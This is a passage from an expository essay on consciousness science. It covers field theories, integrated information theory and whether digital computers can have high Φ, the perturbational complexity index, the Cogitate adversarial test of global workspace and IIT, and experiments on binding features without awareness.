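Functionalists can reply that the insulator makes a relevant difference. They already say that a computation depends partly on what would happen if the inputs were different, in answer to the objection that even a rock could count as running any program. Slicing makes it possible to give the two halves different inputs, which is a reason to count one computation before it and two after. While the insulator is only partly in place, the halves are partly independent, and the number of computations may be indefinite.

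Critics find this hard to accept because it seems there must be a definite number of experiences. Some also think that experience should depend on what a system actually does, not on what it would have done with other inputs. But the puzzle isn't obviously specific to computers, because we can imagine replacing each neuron in a brain with two thinner ones that always fire together, then separating the two sets. A field theorist could say that the number of experiences depends on the number of closed pockets in the field, which is a clear answer if experiences are pockets.

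### Testing field theories

*An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (2014) objects that earlier field theories make an implausible prediction. Suppose a slab of cortex produces an experience, and a surgeon cuts all its outgoing nerve fibres but leaves it in place. Its field would still reach the rest of the brain, so these theories imply that the person could still report the experience. James's point about the severed hearing centre suggests that they couldn't, as does evidence from split-brain patients, whose hemispheres stay side by side after surgery but often can't share the information each receives. Defenders could reply that cutting the fibres changes the field, or that the field is too weak to carry the information. Either reply would make the predictions of a field theory harder to distinguish from those of a theory based on nerve connections.

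Another objection is that mains electricity, radio waves and the powerful magnets in brain scanners don't seem to disturb anyone's consciousness. *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023) replies, among other points, that a scanner's magnetic field has the wrong spatial configuration to interact with a conscious field. If so, a field with the right configuration should change what people experience.

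*Fields or firings?* argues that brain stimulation already provides evidence of this kind. If the brain's field were only a by-product, applying fields from outside shouldn't alter consciousness, but it does. However, as *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* notes, magnetic stimulation also makes nerves fire, so the firing alone could cause the change in experience.

A cleaner experiment would change the field without changing how neurons fire, but people's reports would then stay the same too, because speaking or pressing a button depends on that firing. Experimenters can therefore test whether fields influence neurons, but can't directly test whether fields are conscious. McFadden expects fields to most influence neurons that are already close to firing, as many are when a person is undecided. Researchers could apply fields as weak as the brain's own and see whether decisions change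 in ways they wouldn't predict from nerve connections alone. If they found no effect, that would count heavily against his theory, which says that the conscious field acts on the brain. If they found one, functionalists could accept it as another way the brain makes information jointly available.

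## Must the physical parts of a system be integrated for it to be conscious?

Integrated information theory also traces the unity of experience to the physics of the brain, but to causes and effects rather than a field. Its creator, Giulio Tononi, holds that a system can be conscious only if its physical parts are causally integrated. Anyone who accepts this can agree that a computer has linked content and still deny that it has experiences.

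### The photodiode and the camera

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, imagine a person and a photodiode (a simple light sensor) facing a screen that turns on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps or stays silent. Both can distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person has an experience. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one rules out only the other and gives 1 bit of information. When the person sees darkness, this also rules out every frame of every film the screen might have shown.

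The number of possible states can't be all that separates a conscious system from an unconscious one, because a digital camera also has many. If its chip has a million photodiodes, each either on or off, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states and can carry a million bits of information. It would enter a different state for every frame of every film, but few people think a camera is conscious.

Balduzzi and Tononi point out that the photodiodes in a digital camera's chip don't interact. If someone cut the chip into a million separate photodiodes, the camera would work just as well. Physically, the chip is a million things with one bit each, even though an observer may treat it as one thing with a million bits. A brain, by contrast, stops working properly when its parts lose their connections.

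If the camera isn't conscious, then having many possible states is not enough for consciousness. But the example doesn't show that a lack of integration is the reason the camera isn't conscious, because the camera also doesn't recognize anything, remember anything or decide what to do.

### How to calculate Φ

Balduzzi and Tononi proposed a measure of integration called Φ (the Greek letter phi). They applied it to systems of simple units that are either on or off and that change in steps, each according to a fixed rule. The calculation takes the system's present state and works out which previous states could have led to it. At the start, every previous state counts as equally likely. The information that the whole system specifies is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

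information = H(all previous states) − H(previous states that could have led to the present one)

Two units have four possible states, so the uncertainty starts at 2 bits. If only one of the four could have led to the present state, no uncertainty remains, and the system specifies 2 bits.

We then repeat the calculation for each part on its own, treating any signals from the rest of the system as random noise. Φ is the information that the whole specifies beyond what the parts specify separately. In simple cases we can find it by subtraction. Suppose unit A is now on and unit B is off.

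| | Each unit copies itself | Each unit copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| Previous state, worked out from the whole | A on, B off | A off, B on |
| Information from the whole | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What A alone shows about its own past | It was on | Nothing |
| What B alone shows about its own past | It was off | Nothing |
| Information from the parts | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 0 + 0 = 0 bits |
| Φ | 0 bits | 2 bits |

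A unit that copies its own state is like a memory cell, which keeps its value from one moment to the next. Each such unit completely specifies its own past, so considering two of them together adds nothing. When two units, A and B, copy each other instead, A's present state comes from B and carries no information about A's own past, so only the two units together specify what happened.

In larger systems, the result depends on where we divide the system. For example, four units might form two pairs, where the members of each pair copy each other but the pairs don't interact. The whole system specifies 4 bits. Separating the members of each pair would leave the parts with no information, which would suggest that Φ is 4. Dividing the system between the pairs leaves each pair with its full 2 bits, so Φ is 0. Balduzzi and Tononi use the division that loses the least information, after adjusting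 for the sizes of the parts.

Two systems can behave identically and have different values of Φ. Balduzzi and Tononi describe four units that repeatedly count from 0 to 15 in binary. If the units calculate each step from one another's states, Φ is either 4 bits or 0.19 bits, depending on the number they have reached. If each unit instead produces its part of the same count by playing back its own list of ones and zeros, Φ is always 0.

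Adding connections doesn't always raise Φ either. If every unit sends signals to all the units and they all follow the same rule, the expected value of Φ is at most 1 bit, however many units there are. A high Φ requires units that interact closely but do different things.

### What has changed since 2008?

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. The theory starts from five properties that Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, say every experience must have: it exists for whoever has it, is this particular experience and not another, is a unified whole, has definite limits, and has a structure. For each property, the theory requires a matching causal property in the physical system that has the experience.

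The 2008 measure covered only what a system's present state specified about its past. The theory now covers effects as well as causes, and it requires every part of a conscious system to both influence the rest and respond to it. This excludes feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. Balduzzi and Tononi had calculated a Φ of 0.3 bits for one small feed-forward network when its units were silent, and 1 bit when they all fired. Under the newer rules, its Φ is 0.

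The theory's rule about overlapping systems has also become stricter. In the 2008 version, a unit could belong to several integrated systems at once. Now the most integrated set of units excludes every other set that shares units with it. *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) applies this rule to two people having a conversation. Their brains affect each other, so the pair is integrated to some degree, but much less than each brain is. There are therefore two experiences, and none that belongs to the pair. By the same reasoning, William James's twelve men would not form a group mind even if they talked to one another.

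Under this rule, an experience ends where the most integrated system ends, which offers an answer to the boundary problem. But the rule also has the strange implication that if technology connected two brains so closely that the pair became more integrated than either brain alone, a single new mind would replace both people's minds.

The current theory is also meant to explain what an experience is like. Each group of units within the system has its own causes and effects, which can overlap with those of other groups. Tononi and Boly think the structure formed by these causes, effects and overlaps accounts for everything about the experience. In principle, the structure for a red cup and a blue book could differ from that for a blue cup and a red book. The older dynamic core hypothesis did not specify such a difference. However, Tononi and Boly describe the explanation of objects and colours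 as ongoing work, so the theory does not yet explain feature binding.

The current version calculates Φ differently and measures it in ibits, so its values are not comparable with those from 2008. But the two-unit examples still illustrate the basic requirement, since two units can form a whole if they copy each other but not if each copies only itself.

### Can a digital computer have a high Φ?

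In his 2009 *Scientific American* column, Koch thought that both a single computer and the billions of computers on the internet might have some Φ, and that Φ could turn out to measure a machine's intelligence.

Six years later, he and Tononi separated intelligence from consciousness. They argued that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they behaved exactly like people or ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. A simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, and in their view a simulated brain likewise lacks the causal powers of a real one. To find the computer's Φ, we have to examine its transistors, not the neurons its software simulates.

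Tononi and Koch wrote that they "suspect" a computer would break down into many tiny systems with low Φ, because each component of a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others, but they did not calculate this. An example from Balduzzi and Tononi shows how having so few connections could lower Φ. A single unit that fires only when all eight of its inputs fire appears to integrate 8 bits. But if the unit is made of two-input gates, the signals have to pass through a bottleneck, and Φ is only 1 bit.

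Copying a 64-bit number from one part of a computer to another raises a similar problem. If each bit travels along its own wire, the circuits contain 64 separate pairs of components, and the pairs don't interact with each other, though it may look as if one large unit is affecting another.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a complete example worked out by Graham Findlay and colleagues. They compared a circuit of four logic gates, which formed a single integrated system, with a simple general-purpose computer of 117 gates that could simulate it. The computer reproduced the circuit's behaviour, but its integration as a whole was zero. It divided into smaller groups of gates whose causal structures were unrelated to the simulated circuit.

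*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that a computer would probably break down into parts like this whatever software it ran. Tononi and Boly go further, writing that the theory's postulates can be used to prove that present-day computers would not have our experiences even if they could do everything we do.

The proof depends on those postulates, so someone who rejects them can accept the calculations and still believe that a computer is conscious. Applying the result to real machines also requires some extrapolation. Koch noted in 2009 that calculating Φ was completely impractical even for a roundworm's 302 neurons, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. The small example shows that a simulation need not have the same integration as the system it simulates, but nobody has measured the integration of a whole modern computer.

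### Links between files and connections between parts

Koch used the missing links between his family photographs to illustrate a lack of integration, but adding the links would not raise the memory's Φ. Φ depends on how the memory cells affect one another, and the links would only change which bits the cells hold. If each cell only keeps its own value, Φ is 0 whether the memory contains cross-referenced photographs, unlabelled photographs or random digits.

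Conversely, different wiring can raise Φ without adding any links to the files. Suppose a million memory cells form a ring, and at every step each cell copies the value of the cell behind it. The photographs move round the ring, but a program that counts the steps can still find them. The ring's present state specifies all million bits of its previous state.

If we divide the ring into two halves, each half specifies the previous values of all its own cells except the last one, whose value has moved into the other half. Together, the halves specify 999,998 bits, two fewer than the whole ring. Φ is therefore 2 by the 2008 measure, although the photographs have no more links than before.

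Even a system that is good at associating memories can have low Φ. Balduzzi and Tononi found this in Hopfield networks that had settled into one of their stored patterns.

The theory doesn't rule out conscious machines. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense we are if it had a causal structure very similar to ours. Tononi and Koch say much the same about neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits physically imitate networks of neurons.

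They also suggest how someone could, in principle, give the internet a high Φ. Each computer would act as a single unit, sending an "on" or "off" signal to others and becoming more or less likely to turn on depending on the signals it received. The computers' files would not need to be linked. The theory therefore gives a reason to doubt that Koch's laptop is conscious, but that reason doesn't depend on how his photographs are organized.

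### Conscious grids and power networks

If integration is sufficient for consciousness, some very simple systems should be conscious. One of Balduzzi and Tononi's examples is a square grid of XOR gates, logic circuits that turn on when their inputs differ. Dividing the grid down the middle breaks the connections along the whole cut, so Φ increases with the length of the grid's sides. A grid of a million gates, with a thousand on each side, has a Φ of 1,000 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi presented the grid as an inefficient way to achieve high integration.

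The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used such grids to object to the theory in 2014. A large enough grid would have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it would do nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Aaronson thought that a theory of consciousness should at least match our judgments about clear cases, and that this one did not. Tononi accepted that a large grid would be conscious. He argued that our intuitions about such systems are unreliable, and suggested that grid-like circuits at the back of the cortex might explain why we experience space as extended.

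The camera argument also relies on an intuition, which weakens this reply. If we can trust our judgment that a camera isn't conscious, we need a reason to distrust the same judgment about a grid. A defender could say that the camera only illustrates the theory, and that the theory's support comes from the properties of experience and from evidence about brains.

But the properties of experience don't prove that a conscious system must be physically integrated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, Tononi regards the physical requirements as the best explanation of these properties, not as a logical consequence of them. Someone could therefore agree that every experience is unified but deny that the system having it must be physically irreducible. Tononi and Koch acknowledge there is no proof that the five properties lead to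 only one set of physical requirements.

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argue that the theory mistakes for consciousness what Φ actually measures, which is how effectively a network with varied parts transfers information throughout itself. Power grids, gene-regulation networks, some electronic circuit boards and social networks can all do this, so the theory would imply that they are conscious. Merker and colleagues object that its supporters embrace this implication instead of treating it as evidence against the theory.

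Defenders can use the rule about overlapping systems to deny that a social network is conscious, because each person's brain is far more integrated than the network. The rule doesn't help them with a circuit board, which has no brains among its parts. They could argue that most real circuit boards have low Φ, but they would still have to accept that a suitable one could be conscious.

Both objections challenge the idea that integration is sufficient for consciousness. Someone could agree that grids and circuit boards aren't conscious and still think integration is necessary. That weaker claim would still rule out consciousness in any computer whose physical parts were not integrated.

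### Could the software have the right organization?

Functionalists challenge the claim that physical integration is necessary for consciousness. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who defines functional organization as an "abstract pattern of causal interaction" among a system's components. Two very different physical systems can share this organization if their components have matching states that depend on one another in the same way.

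This requires more than giving the same outputs for the same inputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) contrasts a lookup table, which stores an answer for each input, with a recurrent network that gives the same answers. Their internal workings are so different that a functionalist can consistently say that only the network is conscious. Chalmers holds that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same fine-grained organization, including the causal relations among their internal states.

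A detailed brain simulation could meet this condition. Suppose a program stores a number for each neuron's activity. If an experimenter raises the number for one neuron while the program runs, the numbers for the neurons it connects to will change, just as stimulating the original neuron would affect its neighbours. The simulated neurons therefore depend on one another in a way that experimenters can test, not only in the programmer's interpretation.

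Supporters of integrated information theory can reply that the stored numbers affect one another only through the processor, which uses the same circuits for many simulated neurons. But real neurons also affect one another through intermediate steps, such as releasing chemicals that travel across a synapse, so the functionalist can ask why a processor in the middle should make such a difference.

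The disagreement is partly about which level of description matters. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* accepts that the abstract description of a computation can't determine the level by itself. Integrated information theory's rule is to choose the level at which the system has the most causal power over itself. Tononi and Koch expect that level to be neurons over about a tenth of a second in the brain, and transistors at clock speed in a computer. But the rule comes from the theory's own postulates, so it gives functionalists little reason to change their minds.

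*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that integrated information theory implies that functionalism about consciousness is false, even for a flawless simulation of a human brain. Albantakis and colleagues give a small example of three coin-counting systems that produce the same outputs and move through the same overall sequence of states. One forms a single integrated system of three units with a Φ of 21.01 ibits, while the others have different causal structures.

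*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) uses such examples to explain how, according to the theory, systems can be the same in function but differ in experience. The examples clarify the theory's implications, but they are not evidence that the systems actually differ in experience.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that cases like this make the theory impossible to test. For any recurrent network, some feed-forward network gives the same outputs over a limited period, though it may need many more units. If such a network replaced someone's brain, the person would behave the same way and report the same experiences, but Φ would be 0. An experimenter who relied on reports could never detect the loss of experience that the theory predicts.

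Tononi and Koch had already accepted that a feed-forward copy of the brain would be a "perfect" zombie, behaving like a person but having no experience. They proposed testing the theory first on human consciousness, for example in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, then extending it to systems that can't provide independent evidence of consciousness. They compared this to physicists inferring black holes from general relativity before observations confirmed them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because it isn't clear what could confirm that a machine has no experience.

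### A magnetic pulse and its echo

Some facts about the brain suggest that integration matters. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose most of it have unsteady movement and slurred speech, but they don't report being less conscious. Tononi and Koch explain this by noting that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas specialized areas of the cortex interact closely.

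Because nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, researchers use a simpler measure called the perturbational complexity index. They stimulate the cortex through the skull with a magnetic pulse, then record the electrical response with scalp electrodes. In a conscious person, the response spreads widely and differs from one area to another. When consciousness fades, the response either stays local or spreads uniformly.

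The index measures how much a computer can compress the recorded response. A local or uniform response is repetitive, so it compresses well and gets a low score. A response that is both widespread and varied is harder to compress and gets a high score.

Tononi and Koch report that the index fell in deep sleep, under several anaesthetics, and in patients who had lost consciousness after brain injuries. It was high in every conscious person tested by then. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a threshold using 150 people who could report, sometimes after waking, whether they had been conscious. A score of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

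That perfect result somewhat overstates the index's accuracy, since the researchers chose the threshold to fit those same people. But 36 of 38 other patients who showed minimal signs of consciousness also scored above the threshold. So did nine of 43 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. Some of those nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, although the index alone can't prove that.

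These results are good evidence that human consciousness depends on widespread and varied interactions in the cortex. They are weaker evidence that consciousness is integrated information, because the index doesn't measure Φ. Global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain, also suggests that the response would be more limited in an unconscious person.

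The index doesn't settle the question about computers either. If a computer simulated a brain in enough detail, a simulated magnetic pulse would produce the same complex response and the same high score. A functionalist could take this as evidence of consciousness. A supporter of integrated information theory would say we should test the physical circuits instead. But researchers set the index's threshold for consciousness using human brains, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold to apply to transistors.

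### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate consortium tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each one predicted and which results would count against it. Researchers who were not committed to either theory collected and analysed the data.

For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, magnetic sensors around the head in 102, and electrodes inside the brain in 34 patients.

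Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that, for as long as a picture remained visible, activity at the back of the cortex would carry the contents of experience and areas there would stay synchronized. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

Some results matched the predictions of integrated information theory. The researchers could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy using recordings from electrodes at the back of the cortex. They could also tell which way a face was pointing, and adding recordings from the prefrontal cortex didn't improve their accuracy. Information about whether a picture showed a face or an object lasted about as long as the picture did.

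The evidence for sustained activity was weaker in other ways. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that tracked how long the picture was visible. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen and people could presumably still see which way it was pointing.

The clearest failure was a prediction by the theory's supporters that sustained gamma rhythms would link the earliest visual areas with areas that respond selectively to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief synchrony at lower frequencies, and the initial response to the picture explained most of it. A different method found a connection at gamma frequencies for objects, but it was also brief. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the lack of sustained synchrony contradicts the claim that connections within a network specify consciousness.

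This conclusion calls for caution because electrodes covered the relevant areas only sparsely, and the gamma result for objects came from just four patients. The electrode data were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as likely without a sustained effect as with one, so the evidence against such an effect ranged from almost none to moderate. Synchrony is also an imperfect sign of causal integration, since two brain areas can affect each other without firing in a gamma rhythm, and a shared input can synchronize areas that don't affect each other.

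Global workspace theory did no better, since none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pair of bursts in the main analysis. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed and that the consortium declined to give a verdict.

We can learn little about computers from the experiment because it did not test whether consciousness is Φ. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly, so they tested proposals about how the brain implements it. Supporters of a theory could revise those proposals and keep the core. Even if every prediction had succeeded, functionalists could have said that the brain areas involved mattered because of the functions they performed.

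A prediction about silent neurons would come closer to testing the core of integrated information theory. According to Tononi and Koch, a neuron that happens to be silent can still contribute to an experience, because its silence makes some past and future states of the system less likely. They predict that disabling the neuron would end its contribution, even though it wasn't firing in either case. Theories that attribute experience only to ongoing activity would predict no difference.

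*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on non-human primates and mice, because researchers can intervene more directly on neurons in animals than in people. But functionalists could accept a positive result about silent neurons, since functional organization also includes what the parts would do in other circumstances. To decide between the theories, researchers would need two systems with the same functional organization but different physical integration, and a way to find out about their experiences that didn't depend on what the systems do.

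## Can the brain bind features without consciousness?

If binding were enough for consciousness, the brain could never bind the features of something a person wasn't conscious of. Experimenters test this by hiding pictures, sounds or words from people's awareness and checking whether the brain still combines them. A clear case of unconscious binding would show that consciousness requires more than binding, but a failure to find one is harder to interpret, because hiding something also weakens the brain's response to it.

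### Two theories that link binding to awareness

In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) proposed that synchronised firing of neurons makes people aware of objects. In their account, attention first selects a location, perhaps using a map of what stands out in the scene. Feedback to the brain areas that process colour, shape and motion then makes the neurons representing the object fire together, 40 to 70 times a second. This shared rhythm binds the object's features and puts the object into working memory, and the person becomes aware of it. Crick and Koch thought that only a few separate rhythms could exist at once, which might explain why people can attend to so little at a time.

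They thought the brain needed a rhythm only to bind new combinations of features, which it has to join within a fraction of a second. A neuron that responds to a line binds a set of points without a rhythm, because genes and early development have wired it that way. Long practice can do the same for the parts of a familiar letter. So their theory could be consistent with evidence that people unconsciously bind familiar combinations, but evidence that people do the same with new ones would be a problem for it.

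Roelfsema rejects synchrony as the mechanism of binding but also links binding to awareness. In global workspace theory, people become conscious of an object when the brain amplifies its representation and broadcasts it widely. He cites an experiment in which monkeys looked for faint stimuli that they sometimes missed. The monkeys reported a stimulus only when the signal reached the frontal cortex strongly enough to set off sudden, sustained activity there, which then increased activity in the visual cortex.

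Roelfsema suggests that this broadcast is partly the same process as the spread of faster firing that binds an object's features. When monkeys traced a curve, firing increased almost simultaneously in the visual cortex and in a frontal area that controls eye movements. If he is right, people see whole objects because the process that joins the features also makes them available to the rest of the brain. His proposal is a conjecture, and it is mainly about access consciousness, since the monkeys reported what they had seen. It also allows for unconscious binding by neurons with fixed connections.

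### How do experimenters know that something is unseen?

Two methods of hiding pictures are especially common. In masking, the experimenter shows a picture for a few hundredths of a second, with a jumbled pattern just before or after it. In continuous flash suppression, one eye sees a still picture while the other sees a rapid series of changing patterns. This usually keeps the picture out of awareness much longer than showing each eye a different still image does, according to *Feature-based interaction between masks and target in continuous flash suppression*.

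Experimenters can then ask people whether they saw anything, but cautious people may say no after a faint glimpse. A stricter check is to make them guess something about the picture, such as whether it was upright. If they are right only half the time, they probably didn't see it. The question has to come before they would have forgotten what they saw, and a partial glimpse has to help them answer it.

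Even a good question can mislead if the experimenter asks it too few times. Someone who sees just enough to be right 60 percent of the time has a 24 percent chance of getting 10 or fewer right when asked 20 times. An experimenter who keeps only people with such low scores would count this person as unaware, and would then mistake the effects of a faint glimpse for unconscious processing. If the people who were kept took the test again, their average score would rise, an example of regression to the mean. When the question is asked 200 times, the chance of this person getting half or fewer right falls to about 1 in 400.

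### Stripes, colours and illusory triangles

Keizer, Hommel and Lamme (2015) tested feature binding most directly, in *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding*. They masked a small patch of blurred stripes and tested whether people still bound its orientation to its location. Such tests usually present two items in succession. People respond more slowly if the second item repeats only one of the first item's two features than if it repeats both or neither. The delay suggests that the brain had joined the features and had to separate them again. Keizer and colleagues found that binding did not require consciousness.

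However, orientation and location are easy to bind. Neurons in V1 respond to a particular orientation at a particular place, so fixed connections already join these two features. With only one patch, the brain also has no other object to confuse it with. The result counts against the claim that all binding produces consciousness, but it doesn't show that the brain can unconsciously work out which of two colours belongs to which of two shapes.

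The brain may be able to bind a colour to a shape without awareness when the combination is familiar. *Unconscious Familiarity-based Color-Form Binding* reports evidence for this from patients with visual extinction, who, because of brain damage, fail to notice an object on one side when there is another on the opposite side. Crick and Koch's theory allows for such binding, since long experience could have built the connection between the colour and the shape.

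Other experiments use illusory shapes. If three black discs each have a wedge missing, and the wedges point towards one another, people see a bright triangle between them that isn't there. The brain has to combine all three discs to produce it. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) describe conflicting results. In some studies, people had to be aware of the discs to see the illusion. In another, which used continuous flash suppression, the discs became visible sooner when they formed a triangle than when they were rotated so that they didn't.

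The method of hiding the discs seems to matter. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* cites an experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues in which the brain combined unseen discs during an attentional blink, but not when a mask followed them. An attentional blink is a brief period after people notice one item when they often miss the next. During the blink, the picture reaches the eyes normally, so the brain receives a stronger signal than it does with masking.

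But people who miss the triangle in this way might experience it briefly and be unable to report it because they are still dealing with the first item. The experiment is good evidence of binding without access consciousness. Whether it also shows binding without phenomenal consciousness depends on whether there can be experiences that people can't report.

### Odd objects in hidden scenes

Mudrik, Breska and colleagues (2011) used continuous flash suppression to test whole scenes, some of which contained an object that didn't belong. In an example from Mudrik (2019), a man drinks from a potato instead of a bottle. The odd scenes became visible sooner than the normal ones. Mudrik and colleagues concluded that the brain had related the object to its surroundings before the person was aware of either. Mudrik said in an Association for Psychological Science press release (*Psychologists Discover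 We've Been Underestimating the Unconscious Mind*) that unconscious processes were "much more sophisticated" than scientists had thought.

*Breaking continuous flash suppression* (Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen, 2014) explains that this method measures how long a hidden picture takes to become visible. People respond only once they can see at least part of the picture, so they might report an odd scene sooner because they recognise or react to it differently after it starts to appear. The odd and normal pictures might also differ in contrast or detail, which would affect how quickly they became visible even if the brain had not related the object to the scene.

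In *Scene Integration Without Awareness*, Moors, Boelens and colleagues (2016) tried to repeat the result and to rule out such simple differences between the pictures. They found no convincing evidence for the effect in three experiments.

A second finding seemed to support the first. In *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes*, Mudrik and Koch (2013) masked scenes such as a man pouring coffee into a mug or into a roll of toilet paper. People then judged as quickly as possible whether the object in another, visible scene belonged there. They took longer when the hidden scene had contained an odd object. This test avoids the earlier problem because the hidden scene never becomes visible.

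Mudrik herself failed to reproduce this result. Biderman and Mudrik (2018), in *Evidence for Implicit—But Not Unconscious—Processing of Object-Scene Relations*, found statistical evidence that the unseen scenes had no effect. Odd scenes that people saw only briefly did seem to affect them, so the test could detect an effect when there was some awareness. Brain imaging by Faivre, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes*, also suggested that relating an object to its scene requires awareness. These findings largely undermine what once seemed the strongest evidence that the brain can relate objects to scenes without awareness.

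### A digit nobody sees and a digit nobody hears

In *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*, Faivre, Mudrik and colleagues (2014) tested whether the brain can compare an unseen digit with an unheard one. They showed a written 2, 4, 6 or 8 for 30 milliseconds between masks while a voice spoke a digit very quietly, surrounded by noise. People then clearly saw a letter and heard a letter, and had to say whether the two were the same. If they had unconsciously compared the digits, they should have found it easier to answer "same" after two matching digits and "different" after two that didn't match.

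In the main experiment, 21 people first did 96 trials in which they could see and hear everything, and then 96 with both digits hidden. With the digits hidden, people answered 59 milliseconds faster after matching digits than after different ones when the letters matched. When the letters differed, whether the digits had matched had no reliable effect. In the earlier trials, the effects had been 312 and 232 milliseconds, respectively.

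To check awareness, Faivre and colleagues asked people at the end of each trial whether the digits had matched. People did no better than guessing, even in extra experiments where they answered immediately, so forgetting is unlikely to explain their poor performance. But someone who saw the written digit and missed the spoken one would also have to guess. Faivre and colleagues argue that both masks worked, because people still guessed in two other experiments that hid only one digit and said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any digits.

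The other two experiments had a weaker check. Faivre and colleagues excluded people who were right more than 65 percent of the time, which removed 9 of 26 people from one experiment and 6 of 28 from the other. Someone whose true accuracy was 60 percent would pass that check about 85 percent of the time. Nobody exceeded the limit in the main experiment, so such exclusions can't explain its result.

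A greater concern is that the results are inconsistent. When both digits or only the written one were hidden, people tended to answer faster after matching digits, whether or not the letters matched, but when only the spoken digit was hidden, they tended to answer more slowly after matching digits. Faivre and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reversal but don't know which is right. A reliable difference in either direction would show that the brain had compared the digits, but an effect that reverses between experiments and only narrowly reaches statistical significance could easily be due to chance.

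A fourth experiment, with 22 people, left out the training with visible and audible digits and found no effect. Faivre and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain must learn to make the comparison consciously before it can do so unconsciously. But the trained and untrained groups may not really differ. For matching letters, the untrained group's average effect was 25 milliseconds, and the ranges of plausible values for the two groups overlap widely.

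### Learning pairs of unseen words

Katharina Henke's group has tested whether people can remember pairs of words they never consciously saw. In a 2012 study, Thomas Reber, Henke and colleagues showed people pairs such as "winter" and "red", and later "red" and "computer", masked so that people didn't consciously see them. A minute afterwards, they asked people how well two visible words went together. The hidden pairs affected people's judgments of "winter" and "computer", although these two words had never appeared together. The hippocampus was also more active when hidden pairs shared a word than when they didn't.

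If this result is right, the brain can unconsciously bind two arbitrary words shown together and then link that pair to another. That would challenge Crick and Koch much more strongly than unconscious binding of a familiar colour to a familiar shape. *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues, 2021) describes another study from Henke's group, in which people learned to connect unseen words with pictures or with made-up words. The effects lasted 15 to 25 minutes, which Hirschhorn and colleagues call surprising because the effects of unseen stimuli normally fade quickly. Other striking results have failed to replicate, which is a reason for independent teams to repeat these experiments too.

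An unseen cue may also reactivate a link that somebody formed consciously. In an experiment by Nickel, Henke and Hannula (2015, *Relational Memory Is Evident in Eye Movement Behavior*), people studied clearly visible pairs of scenes and faces. They later looked at three of these faces just after a masked scene, and their eye movements suggested that they remembered which face belonged with it. This experiment tested the unconscious use of an existing link, so it doesn't show that people can form a new one without awareness.

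### Does consciousness extend how much the brain can combine?

Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014), in *Information integration without awareness*, tried to explain why some things seem to combine unconsciously and others don't. They proposed that the brain can unconsciously combine items that are close together in space, time or meaning, but needs consciousness to combine items that are further apart. They call these ranges "windows of integration". They also thought unconscious integration was limited to simple associations or ones people already learned consciously.

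By 2021, the evidence on meaning fitted this hypothesis best. Hirschhorn and colleagues describe a study in which people responded differently to two hidden words from the same category, such as "pear" and "orange", than to an unrelated pair, such as "pear" and "hammer". But other researchers failed to repeat a well-known 2012 finding that people could unconsciously understand whole sentences, and found no effect even for two-word phrases. In another experiment, people saw a shape that could be a B or a 13. They were more likely to read it as 13 when the hidden items were numbers and as B when they were letters. It made no difference whether B would have completed a word with the hidden letters. The brain had apparently registered that the hidden items were letters without reading them as part of a word.

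The findings on distance in space are less clear. Researchers measure it in degrees of the visual field, where a thumb held at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. Most studies found unconscious integration across less than 3 degrees. Results conflict above 4 degrees. One experiment found unconscious integration across 12.6 degrees, but its participants missed the shape because they were attending to something else, so they too may have had an experience they couldn't report.

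The results on combining information over time conflict even more. One study found that people could unconsciously combine words separated by short intervals but not by long ones. Two others found unconscious integration, one of grammar over 1.3 seconds and the other of a change in a series of pictures over 3.3 seconds. Hirschhorn and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to give more weight to meaning. In their version, the brain can unconsciously combine simple information over longer periods than complex information.

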